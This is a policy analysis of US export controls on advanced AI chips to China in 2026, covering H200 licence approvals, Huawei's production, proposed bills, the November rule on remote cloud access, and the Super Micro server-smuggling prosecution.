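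This left the buyers with very few places to install the chips. Under the American rule, a Chinese company could not expect permission to install its H200s in Malaysia or Singapore. Hong Kong satisfied both governments, because Beijing treated it as outside the mainland and Washington treated it as part of China. But it lacked the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

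In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, and that it was no longer shipping them. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

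Two days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The figures cover both Nvidia and AMD from December 2025 to May 2026. Export licence applications are normally confidential, but Mast, the committee's chairman, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish this information.

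| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Exporters asked to sell, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved in the same period | 879,868 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Delivered to Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 each to "several" |

Nobody has published the total number of chips delivered. If each of the ten approved companies that Reuters counted had received 10,000 chips, the total would be 100,000, or 11% of the number approved. The $2.4 billion in Nvidia revenue gives a similar estimate of 80,000 chips, at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

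The Hong Kong figure is harder to explain. At the same price, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, far more than Nvidia said it had sold. Kessler's testimony leaves little room for large shipments before mid-July, so earlier sales can't account for the difference. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the stock, or the estimate may be too high. The licence records don't settle which explanation is right, because they stop in May. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that their entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

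The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, all of them on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The four allocations make up 31% of the total, but that is a share of approvals and doesn't show where delivered chips went. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some of the buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licences.

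McGuire was essentially asking whether the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review. The department replied that the January rule imposed significant additional requirements on applicants. Nvidia said that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that exporters asked for, so it was not approving applications automatically, but the totals do not show why it rejected the rest or left them undecided.

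### The case for selling

The administration argued that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", in a statement quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Programmers write AI code for Nvidia chips with a set of tools called CUDA, and moving that code to another company's chips takes time and money. The argument is that if Chinese developers can keep buying Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to switch, and Huawei has fewer customers to pay for its next design. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

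Nvidia also said that income from China pays for research in the United States. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported.

The committee's own report contains good evidence for the software argument. It found that most Chinese AI companies remained tied to CUDA, and that the alternatives were split among a dozen chipmakers whose software did not work together. Alperovitch dismissed the argument by comparing it to selling rockets to the Soviet Union in the hope that they would become addicted to American space technology. The comparison fits the military risk but not the software argument, because a rocket has no community of outside programmers who would have to rewrite their work to use another model.

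A better objection is that Chinese officials understood the strategy and planned to avoid it. Wei Shaojun, the vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said in January that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better", and that China would eventually match or overtake its competitors. The committee believed that China was using domestic chips for less demanding work and saving the H200s for its best models. Imports would then meet an immediate need while Huawei kept a protected market.

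The sales record supports this objection. Chinese companies would become dependent on the chips only if they bought a lot of them, and Beijing kept purchases low even though the companies wanted more. Nvidia's supporters could answer that Beijing's wariness suggests the chips do create dependence. That may be right, but the policy still cannot work unless Beijing allows the purchases, and the events of 2026 gave little reason to expect that it would.

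The argument that sales to China fund Nvidia's research is weaker. The $2.4 billion was a substantial sum, but Nvidia had taken in $57 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, when it sold almost no advanced chips to China. A company of that size does not need Chinese customers to pay for its research. The money might matter more if China bought the millions of chips that exporters had asked to sell, but the objections to selling them would then be stronger too.

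### The case against, and Huawei's output

The committee and Alperovitch thought that licensed sales would relieve a shortage that China could not relieve alone. How much the sales would help depends on what Chinese companies, especially Huawei, can make. By Huawei's published specifications, a 950PR does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, about half as much as an H200. By this measure, the 750,000 chips Huawei planned to make would equal about 380,000 H200s.

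The committee was right that licensed sales could matter a great deal to China. The 400,000 H200s it warned about would have given China slightly more computing power than Huawei's entire plan, and the 879,868 chips that BIS approved would have given it more than twice as much as the plan. Even 100,000 H200s would have added about a quarter of the plan's total. These comparisons count only arithmetic speed, and the H200's faster memory would widen the gap for many uses.

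Huawei may also miss its target. The committee cites an estimate that only 5% to 20% of the AI chips Huawei makes work, compared with 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. The same research found that China would make enough of this memory in 2026 for about 275,000 of Huawei's earlier 910C chips. If a 950PR needs about as much memory as a 910C, Huawei could make 750,000 only with stockpiled or imported memory, unless the memory estimate is much too low. Huawei has relied on stockpiles before, and every known disassembly of its AI chips has revealed foreign parts.

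Moolenaar did not explain how he equated Huawei's plan with "less than one week of quality-adjusted U.S. AI chip production", but the research behind the committee's report allows a rough check. According to that research, the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for making advanced processors, after adjusting for quality. At that ratio, a year of Chinese production equals about ten days of American and allied production. After allowing for defective chips, the ratio rises to 170 or 180, and a year of Chinese production equals about two days. Moolenaar's figure falls between these two estimates.

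The match could be partly luck, because the ratios describe China's whole capacity in an earlier year and he was talking about one company's plan. Huawei's planned 750,000 950PRs are equivalent to about 167,000 B200s. For the claim to hold, American companies would need to produce that much every week, or the equivalent of 8.7 million B200s a year. That is plausible if the count includes chips from Google, Amazon and AMD as well as Nvidia. "U.S. production" also has to mean chips that American companies design, since factories in Taiwan make most of them.

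If Moolenaar was right, however, his claim weakens another of the committee's arguments, that sales to China "come at the direct expense of U.S. AI capacity". All the chips that BIS approved come to about 2.3 times Huawei's plan. If that plan equals less than a week of American production, the approvals equal little more than two weeks of it at most. The gap in output makes an H200 very valuable to China, but it also means that the United States gives up relatively little computing power by selling one.

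The committee's complaint is more convincing about particular parts. TSMC's advanced packaging lines, which join processors to their memory, could not keep up with demand. All three major makers of high-bandwidth memory had warned of shortages in 2026, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were reportedly asking one of them, Micron, for as much as it could deliver at any price. An H200 has about three quarters of the memory of the newer B200 but less than half its speed, so it uses these parts less efficiently. The supply condition in the January rule does not deal with this well, because an exporter could truthfully certify that its own American orders were on time while another American company waited for memory.

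If 600,000 H200s are stockpiled unused in Hong Kong, that would be the worst result for both governments. That many H200s contain enough memory for more than 400,000 B200s.

The sales record does not show large licensed purchases closing the gap in computing power. Beijing prevented that, at least until November, but it could change its decision if Huawei fell short or Chinese companies lobbied harder. Further sales remained possible after Nvidia's halt in November because neither BIS nor Congress had withdrawn the January policy.

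### The AI OVERWATCH and SCALE Acts

The committee proposed two bills that would give Congress more control over these sales. It described the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) as requiring licences for advanced chips bound for "countries of concern". Chips such as the H200 already needed a licence, so the more important change comes after BIS decides to grant one. Alperovitch listed three elements: notice to Congress before an export goes ahead, safeguards against military use that the government can verify, and a guarantee that exports do not reduce the domestic supply.

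The House bill's procedure is modelled on the one for arms sales. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence by passing a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. Advance notice might still have an effect even if Congress could not block a sale. Under the bill, Congress would have learned of the approvals for Tencent and Alibaba before any chips shipped, rather than from a surprise release months afterwards.

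According to Faisal, the bill would also ban sales of newer chips for at least 18 months. The ban would cover chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. BIS already generally refused licences for these chips, but it could drop that policy as quickly as it had dropped the one on the H200, whereas a ban in law would bind the administration until it expired. The ban would not cover the H200, so the bill falls short of the complete end to licences that Alperovitch wanted, though he called it "a sound framework".

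The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026. In July Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, got his version into the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD then lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, publicly objected to Nvidia's influence.

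*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by October the full House had passed its defence bill, while only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's. Tim Scott's endorsement of the AI OVERWATCH Act in December made it more likely to be included in the final version. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act would have a much better chance of becoming law as part of that bill than alone. It was not yet law in early December.

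The SCALE Act would instead tie the export limit to what China can produce for itself in quantity, and the limit would rise as Chinese production improved. If BIS accepted that Huawei was making the 950PR at scale, for example, a limit based on processing scores might be around 8,000. Nvidia could then sell chips that rival Huawei's, but not the H200. This would address part of the administration's case, because American companies could compete for Chinese customers without selling them anything much better than they could buy at home.

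It would also require the government to decide what "at scale" means, and the two sides disagree about how much Huawei produces. A limit based on Huawei's target would be too generous if the company missed it, while one based on confirmed production would lag behind actual output. Huawei would have a reason to exaggerate its output if it wanted better American chips for its customers, or to hide it if it wanted to keep competitors away.

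The SCALE Act had made much less progress. The committee gave bill numbers for the other five acts it recommended in April but not for this one, which suggests that nobody had yet introduced it. It does not appear to be among the export-control measures that lawmakers were trying to add to the defence bill in December.

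## Renting US chips in data centres outside China

Chinese companies get far more American computing power by renting it abroad than by buying chips under licence. In October 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that they could remotely use the equivalent of about one million H100s that year, and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (cited in ServerNews, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). Licensed deliveries of the H200, which has the same peak speed, came to perhaps 100,000. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could account for about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027 (cited in Chan, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, Associated Press, 2026). These estimates are rough because nobody publishes a list of who rents which chips.

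### Why renting was legal

Renting a GPU normally involves no export, re-export or transfer, because the chip stays in its rack while the customer sends it code and data and gets results back. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS had long treated software in much the same way. Sending a program abroad or offering it for download there was an export, but letting a foreign customer use it on an American server was not, as long as the customer received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

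Training produces a model's valuable weights, which a company can copy to China over the internet. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of some advanced models, but BIS removed that control in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not import into China to train a model in Malaysia, then run the model in Shenzhen on chips it could import.

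There were some exceptions even before November. Section 744.6 of the regulations, which Alperovitch cited in his testimony, forbids "support" for weapons programmes and military intelligence, and support can include services. In May 2025 BIS warned chip suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud provider would train models for such purposes on behalf of a Chinese company. The licences for H200 sales to China also had conditions on remote users. None of these rules stopped ordinary commercial training.

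### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. The project would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, according to Reuters. Tom's Hardware described who would supply and own the equipment, which makes it possible to follow the chips from purchase to training:

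1. Aivres, a company that builds servers with Nvidia GPUs, supplies 500 rack-sized systems. Each contains 72 GPUs, and 500 × 72 = 36,000.
2. Aolani takes delivery in Malaysia. In March 2026 it needed no US licence for this, provided it had no Chinese parent. ByteDance would have needed one, even if it had ordered through a Malaysian subsidiary.
3. Aolani owns and operates the cluster.
4. ByteDance's engineers connect over the internet, load their code and training data, and run the training. They can then copy the finished weights to wherever ByteDance wants to use the model.

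The cluster's peak speed would equal that of about 82,000 H100s, or of more than a fifth of all the 950PR chips that Huawei planned to make. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. The Journal reported that ByteDance wanted the Malaysian chips for research outside China and to meet growing demand from customers worldwide.

Nvidia said ByteDance could legally use such a cluster if the builders had complied with export controls. Aolani told Reuters that it complied fully with the rules. Both were probably right, based on the reported facts. The House Select Committee on the CCP called Aolani an "offshore compute conduit", but discussed the deal in the part of its report on what China can buy.

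Tom's Hardware noted that the source of the money for the project was uncertain. Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware, so the project would be roughly 25 times the size of its existing business. A lender might finance the purchase if Aolani had a long contract with ByteDance, which is a common way to fund a data centre. But if ByteDance paid for the racks itself and had sole use of them until they wore out, Aolani would be little more than their nominal owner. Regulators could then argue that ByteDance was the real end user.

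Less is publicly known about Alibaba. The committee cited a report that the company was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips, and wrote that Chinese technology companies were training their most advanced models abroad in this way. It did not say how many chips Alibaba used or who owned them. If Alibaba owned them, its suppliers would have needed a licence for any controlled chips they delivered after November 2023. When BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences.

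### Data centres as cover for smuggling

A company can also order servers for a data centre in Malaysia and then send them on to China. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

An honest operator and a front company can submit identical paperwork, because the buyer declares the end user before delivery and any crime usually happens afterwards. The usual warning signs don't distinguish the two very well. A small company that orders far more equipment than it has ever operated looks suspicious, but Aolani also fits that description. Payments from China are also ambiguous. In one smuggling case on the committee's list, companies in Hong Kong and mainland China allegedly paid for the chips in place of the stated end users, but a lawful operator whose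 main customer is ByteDance would also receive large sums from a Chinese company.

Physical evidence, such as electricity use, is more useful. A rack of the kind Aolani ordered draws about 120 kilowatts, so 500 racks would need about 60 megawatts. If the servers had gone to China, the electricity bill in Malaysia would be far too low. But even a fully occupied data centre could be illegal if the operator had a Chinese parent company and its supplier had no licence.

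### The Remote Access Security Act and customer checks

The committee wanted the government to treat remote access like an export. It asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) and to direct BIS to require licences for cloud access to controlled chips. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version of the Act. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office, points out that the Export Control Reform Act does not explicitly mention remote access.

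The Act would extend export controls to a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. BIS would get clear authority to restrict rentals and would decide which ones needed a licence, but the Act itself would not ban them. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law by early December.

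Alperovitch wanted cloud providers to follow "Know Your Customer" rules like those for banks. The Commerce Department had proposed such rules for American providers and their foreign resellers in January 2024. Alperovitch cited ByteDance's deal with Aolani as an example, but identity checks alone would not have prevented it, because Aolani knew its customer and the rental was legal. Checks become important once the law limits whom a provider may serve, because a Chinese developer could then try to rent through a shell company or a reseller.

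Moolenaar proposed a milder measure in June 2026 with Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey. Their Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill might help a provider that already wants to report a customer, but providers have little reason to report customers they profit from.

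### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted before Congress did. Its rule, set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates rentals indirectly by controlling the supply of chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS reviews applications case by case.

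"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across the chips. A B200 scores 36,000, so the limit is 333 B200s. Aolani's planned cluster would be about 108 times the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between connected buildings.

A company can still do a lot with 333 B200s. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. If the B200s ran at the same fraction of their peak speed, 333 of them could do the same work in about five months. The limit is a much greater obstacle to training the largest models, which requires many thousands of chips working closely together.

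If an operator buys chips for other customers and later gives Chinese companies more than the permitted amount of computing power, the rule also requires it to get a licence at that point. Data centres that were already over that limit have until 17 February 2027 to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS seems to be relying on operators' need for more chips, since it has little direct control over those already installed. Data centres and chip exporters must also investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, so the rule contains much of what Alperovitch had asked for.

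In December 2026 Chinese companies could still lawfully rent American chips in several ways:

- **Small amounts:** A data centre could provide computing power up to the 12 million limit.
- **Licensed services:** BIS could approve larger amounts.
- **Recommendation systems:** BIS exempted the commercial systems that choose products or posts for users. TikTok depends on one, so the exemption could be valuable to ByteDance. Operators may find it hard to confirm that a customer isn't also using the chips to train a language model.
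- **Existing services:** Data centres had until February to get a licence.
- **Data centres in the United States:** The new rule appears to leave these out, because a chip sold to a data centre in Texas has not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate them too.

### Objections and early effects

Critics of such restrictions point to their cost. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about five times the cost of the Aolani project, though some of the delayed business may resume under licence. Nvidia warned customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to Morales's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026).

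Another objection is that Chinese customers will move to providers outside the United States. That would seriously weaken a rule covering only American cloud companies, since a Malaysian competitor could offer the same Nvidia chips. The November rule largely avoids this problem because it applies to the chips, whoever owns the data centre. To escape the rule, a competitor would need chips made without American technology, and Huawei cannot yet supply enough of its own.

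The longer-term risk to American business is greater. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic suppliers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent was considering moving as much as half. Supporters of the rule can reply that Beijing was already pushing companies toward domestic suppliers when it held back H200 imports. Industry executives told ChinaTechNews that relying on Chinese chips could slow the development of AI models.

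Enforcement abroad is the hardest part because BIS has to find out who is using a data centre in another country, possibly through several intermediaries, and a supplier needs a licence only if it knows about the Chinese customer. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questioned whether BIS had the capacity to do this. BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on chips, but it would first have to detect the evasion.

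There is also a security argument for allowing some rentals. An operator can cut off a remote customer, but the United States loses most of its control over a chip once it is in China. If Chinese companies can't rent, some may turn to smugglers. The black market was already lucrative before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the price of a rack of B300s, a newer chip than the B200, had reached $2.8 million. The counterargument is that a company can copy a model's weights before it loses access, so cutting it off later doesn't undo the training.

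The restrictions seem to have hurt Chinese developers. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that losing access to computing abroad could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. But these reports appeared within about two weeks of the rule taking effect, when existing data centres still had months to apply for licences. Nvidia may have caused some of the disruption, because it had already required its overseas cloud partners to get 51% of their business from non-Chinese customers.

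Beijing called the rule "economic coercion". The rule's long-term effect will depend heavily on how many licences BIS grants. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, judged that Washington would probably end up between making deals with China and strictly enforcing its controls. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the 12 million limit or the exemption for recommendation systems.

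## The $2.5 billion server case

Moolenaar's main example of chip smuggling at the April hearing was *United States v. Liaw*, a federal criminal case in Manhattan (26 Cr. 100). Prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer, worked with others to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They made the charges public on 19 March 2026, four weeks before the hearing. One defendant has since pleaded guilty. On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the original charges, and connected the case to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials already suspected of passing on chips.

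### The defendants and the charges

Prosecutors have charged four men. The table gives their roles as the prosecutors describe them.

| Defendant | Role | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Super Micro co-founder, director and senior vice president | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | General manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office | Fugitive |
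| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker and "fixer" | Pleaded guilty, awaiting sentence |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Owner of several Chinese companies | Fugitive |

Prosecutors have not charged anyone else in this case, including Super Micro, Nvidia, Megaspeed, the Southeast Asian company or any of their other executives.

Liaw, a 71-year-old US citizen, helped found Super Micro in 1993 and joined its board in 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Federal agents arrested him and Sun in California on the day the charges became public. Scannell reported for CNN that Liaw got bail while Sun stayed in custody awaiting a hearing. Chang is a citizen of Taiwan and Shao of China. The United States has no extradition treaty with either place, so the two men may never face trial if they stay there.

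In March the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* listed three counts against each of the original defendants. The most serious, conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, carries up to 20 years in prison. The other two, conspiring to smuggle goods out of the United States and conspiring to defraud the United States, carry up to five years each. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Shao faces the same three counts, which carry a combined maximum of 30 years. Judges rarely impose the maximum on every count.

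"Defraud" has a broad meaning here. The government does not have to show that it lost money, because the offence also covers using deceit to obstruct the work of a federal agency, in this case the Commerce Department.

All three counts charge conspiracy, so the crime is the agreement to break the law. Prosecutors must prove that a defendant knowingly joined that agreement, but a jury could convict Liaw without deciding how many servers reached China.

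### How a server allegedly reached China

Prosecutors have not named the Southeast Asian buyer, which they call "Company-1." They don't name Super Micro either, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns people associated with it. According to the Justice Department, Liaw and Chang worked closely with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly told executives at Company-1 to order servers from Super Micro, supposedly for Company-1 itself.

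Export controls rely heavily on suppliers to question suspicious orders. Here, two of Super Micro's own managers allegedly arranged the orders and had to deceive the rest of the company. Super Micro's compliance team checked whether sales were lawful and had to approve the allocation of servers to Company-1. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave the team false documents that named Company-1 as the end user.

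As Company-1 bought more, the compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang then worked to get the holds lifted, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account of the March indictment. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Prosecutors say he also worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

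The leases purported to show where the servers were housed. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at up to $500,000 each, or at least 5,000 machines. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 5,000 of them would need 50 megawatts, before counting the cooling. Few buildings in Southeast Asia can supply that much power. A lease is much easier to fake than the electricity bill, particularly if the auditor is sympathetic to the company.

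Super Micro shipped the servers, often assembled in the United States, to its own facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. On paper these were routine deliveries, which could be lawful without a licence.

But US rules treat a shipment that only passes through a country as an export to its final destination. If the defendants intended the servers for China from the start, as prosecutors allege, the offence began when the servers left the United States, and the false end-user papers made a prohibited export to China look like two lawful deliveries.

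Company-1 allegedly used a shipping firm to repackage the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The Justice Department alleges that throughout the scheme, the defendants, the brokers and Company-1's executives used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to keep the compliance team and US authorities from finding out. At trial, these messages may be stronger evidence than the boxes that the defendants acted willfully, because someone who only sold servers to a dishonest customer would have no reason to discuss delivery addresses in China.

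The indictment lists H100, H200 and B200 chips, and neither Super Micro nor the defendants had a licence to send any of them to China. The January 2026 change in H200 policy does not excuse earlier shipments, but it means the government was prosecuting people for sending H200s to China while approving other companies' applications to do so.

### The dummy servers

Super Micro audited Company-1's purchases in August 2025. Prosecutors say the servers were already in China by then, so the defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working physical replicas where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. The government published photographs of some of the replicas in a warehouse Company-1 had rented.

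The Commerce Department ran its own check in December 2025, and the defendants allegedly reused some of the same dummy servers. Before the visit, Sun and a person prosecutors call "Broker-1" took dummy servers out of their boxes. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummy servers and boxes, then repacked everything in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them, and the Justice Department published images of the two with *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the New York prosecutors' version of the March announcement.

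Serial numbers link each server to a sale, but an inspector who only compares the stickers with a list of sales would have to examine a server or switch it on to discover that it was a replica. According to AsiaOne's report on the indictment, Sun also made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the December inspection. The government has called the staging an "attempt" to pass the inspection and has not said whether it fooled the officer.

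Even a successful inspection would have come too late to stop some of the largest shipments. Prosecutors say these went to China in April and May 2025, about three months before Super Micro's audit and seven months before the government's visit. An inspector who found the replicas in December could still have exposed the scheme and prevented further sales.

Moolenaar described the label swapping in his opening statement but wrongly said that Liaw and a conspirator had used the hair dryer. The Justice Department named Sun and Broker-1, and it has not alleged that Liaw was in the warehouse.

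The difference matters because the cases against Liaw and Sun rest on different evidence. The footage shows Sun, who has since admitted his guilt. It could still help to convict Liaw, because under American law a conspirator can be responsible for what the others do to carry out the plan. Liaw denies the charges, and the evidence prosecutors have made public against him is largely messages and what they say he did inside the company. Moolenaar's version put Liaw in the footage instead of Sun, a month after the government had published the correct names.

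### What the $2.5 billion measures

The Justice Department alleged in March that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, which is the figure usually used to describe the case. It separately alleged that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

Neither number is the total value of the diverted servers. The $510 million covers only a few weeks and only servers assembled in the United States. Some of Company-1's servers came from factories elsewhere, and these also needed a licence to go to China. The $2.5 billion covers everything Company-1 bought over two years, and the government did not allege in March that every one of those servers ended up in China.

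If the allegations are true, the real total is probably well above $510 million. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023 and became "more brazen over time", so there were presumably other shipments before and after those few weeks. They also describe thousands of dummy servers, far more than anyone would need to hide a small number of missing machines. Most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers could plausibly have gone to China, but the government has not published enough to establish this.

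The number of chips depends on prices, which the government did not give. The table assumes that a server with eight GPUs cost between $300,000 and $500,000, a reasonable range for the chips in the indictment.

| Value of servers | Number of servers | Number of GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| $510 million | 1,000 to 1,700 | 8,000 to 14,000 |
| $2.5 billion | 5,000 to 8,300 | 40,000 to 67,000 |

On these assumptions, even the low estimate means that a single alleged smuggling ring moved about as many GPUs to China in a few weeks as Tencent received under licence in the summer of 2026.

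One official statement suggests a smaller quantity. In the national version of the March announcement, James Barnacle, the head of the FBI's New York office, referred to "hundreds of servers". In the New York prosecutors' version, the same remark reads "significant quantities of servers". Fewer than a thousand servers could be worth $510 million only if they cost more than $510,000 each on average. The newest models may cost that much, but a total in the hundreds is hard to reconcile with thousands of replicas, so "hundreds" was probably a loose description.

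Many journalists have treated the larger figure as the value of the diverted servers. Scannell wrote in March that prosecutors had charged the three men with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. AsiaOne described a conspiracy "to divert about $2.5 billion" worth of technology. That wording is safer because people can conspire to divert more than they ship.

Reports of the December indictment also differ. ChinaTechNews' *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) describes a scheme to divert around $2.5 billion worth of servers. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives the value as more than about $2.5 billion and does not mention the $510 million.

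The news reports are weak evidence that prosecutors now believe all of Company-1's servers went to China, since reporters had already described the March charges in much the same way. Prosecutors may have reached that conclusion after nine more months of investigation and a guilty plea, but the headlines of the official announcements are slight evidence against it. The New York prosecutors' March headline included the phrase "Billions of Dollars' Worth of Servers". The headline of the Justice Department's December announcement, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), has "Significant Quantities" and no dollar amount.

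"$2.5 billion case" was a fair label for Moolenaar to use for the sales that prosecutors were investigating, but it did not measure how much had reached China. Whether the case "would be" the largest export control violation in US history, as he suggested, depends partly on which of the two amounts one uses.

### Sun's guilty plea

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. He admitted the three conspiracies in the original indictment and a fourth, to obstruct justice. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

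Before October, the public had only the government's account of the scheme and a few photographs. One of the people in the photographs has now accepted criminal responsibility, which is the strongest evidence so far that the scheme existed. A conspiracy requires at least two people, so at least one other person must have been involved.

Sun could have conspired with Broker-1 or with Company-1's executives rather than with Liaw. American courts generally don't let prosecutors use one defendant's guilty plea as proof that another is guilty. Sun could still testify against Liaw, and judges often postpone a cooperating witness's sentencing until after the trial, which might explain the 11-month gap. But the published accounts of the deal don't give its terms. If Sun testifies, Liaw's lawyers can argue that Sun is helping the government in the hope of a shorter sentence.

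### Shao and Megaspeed

The superseding indictment describes a second way servers allegedly reached Chinese buyers. Prosecutors say Shao paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies as a front for the orders. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), an Associated Press report, this is the Trump administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia chips.

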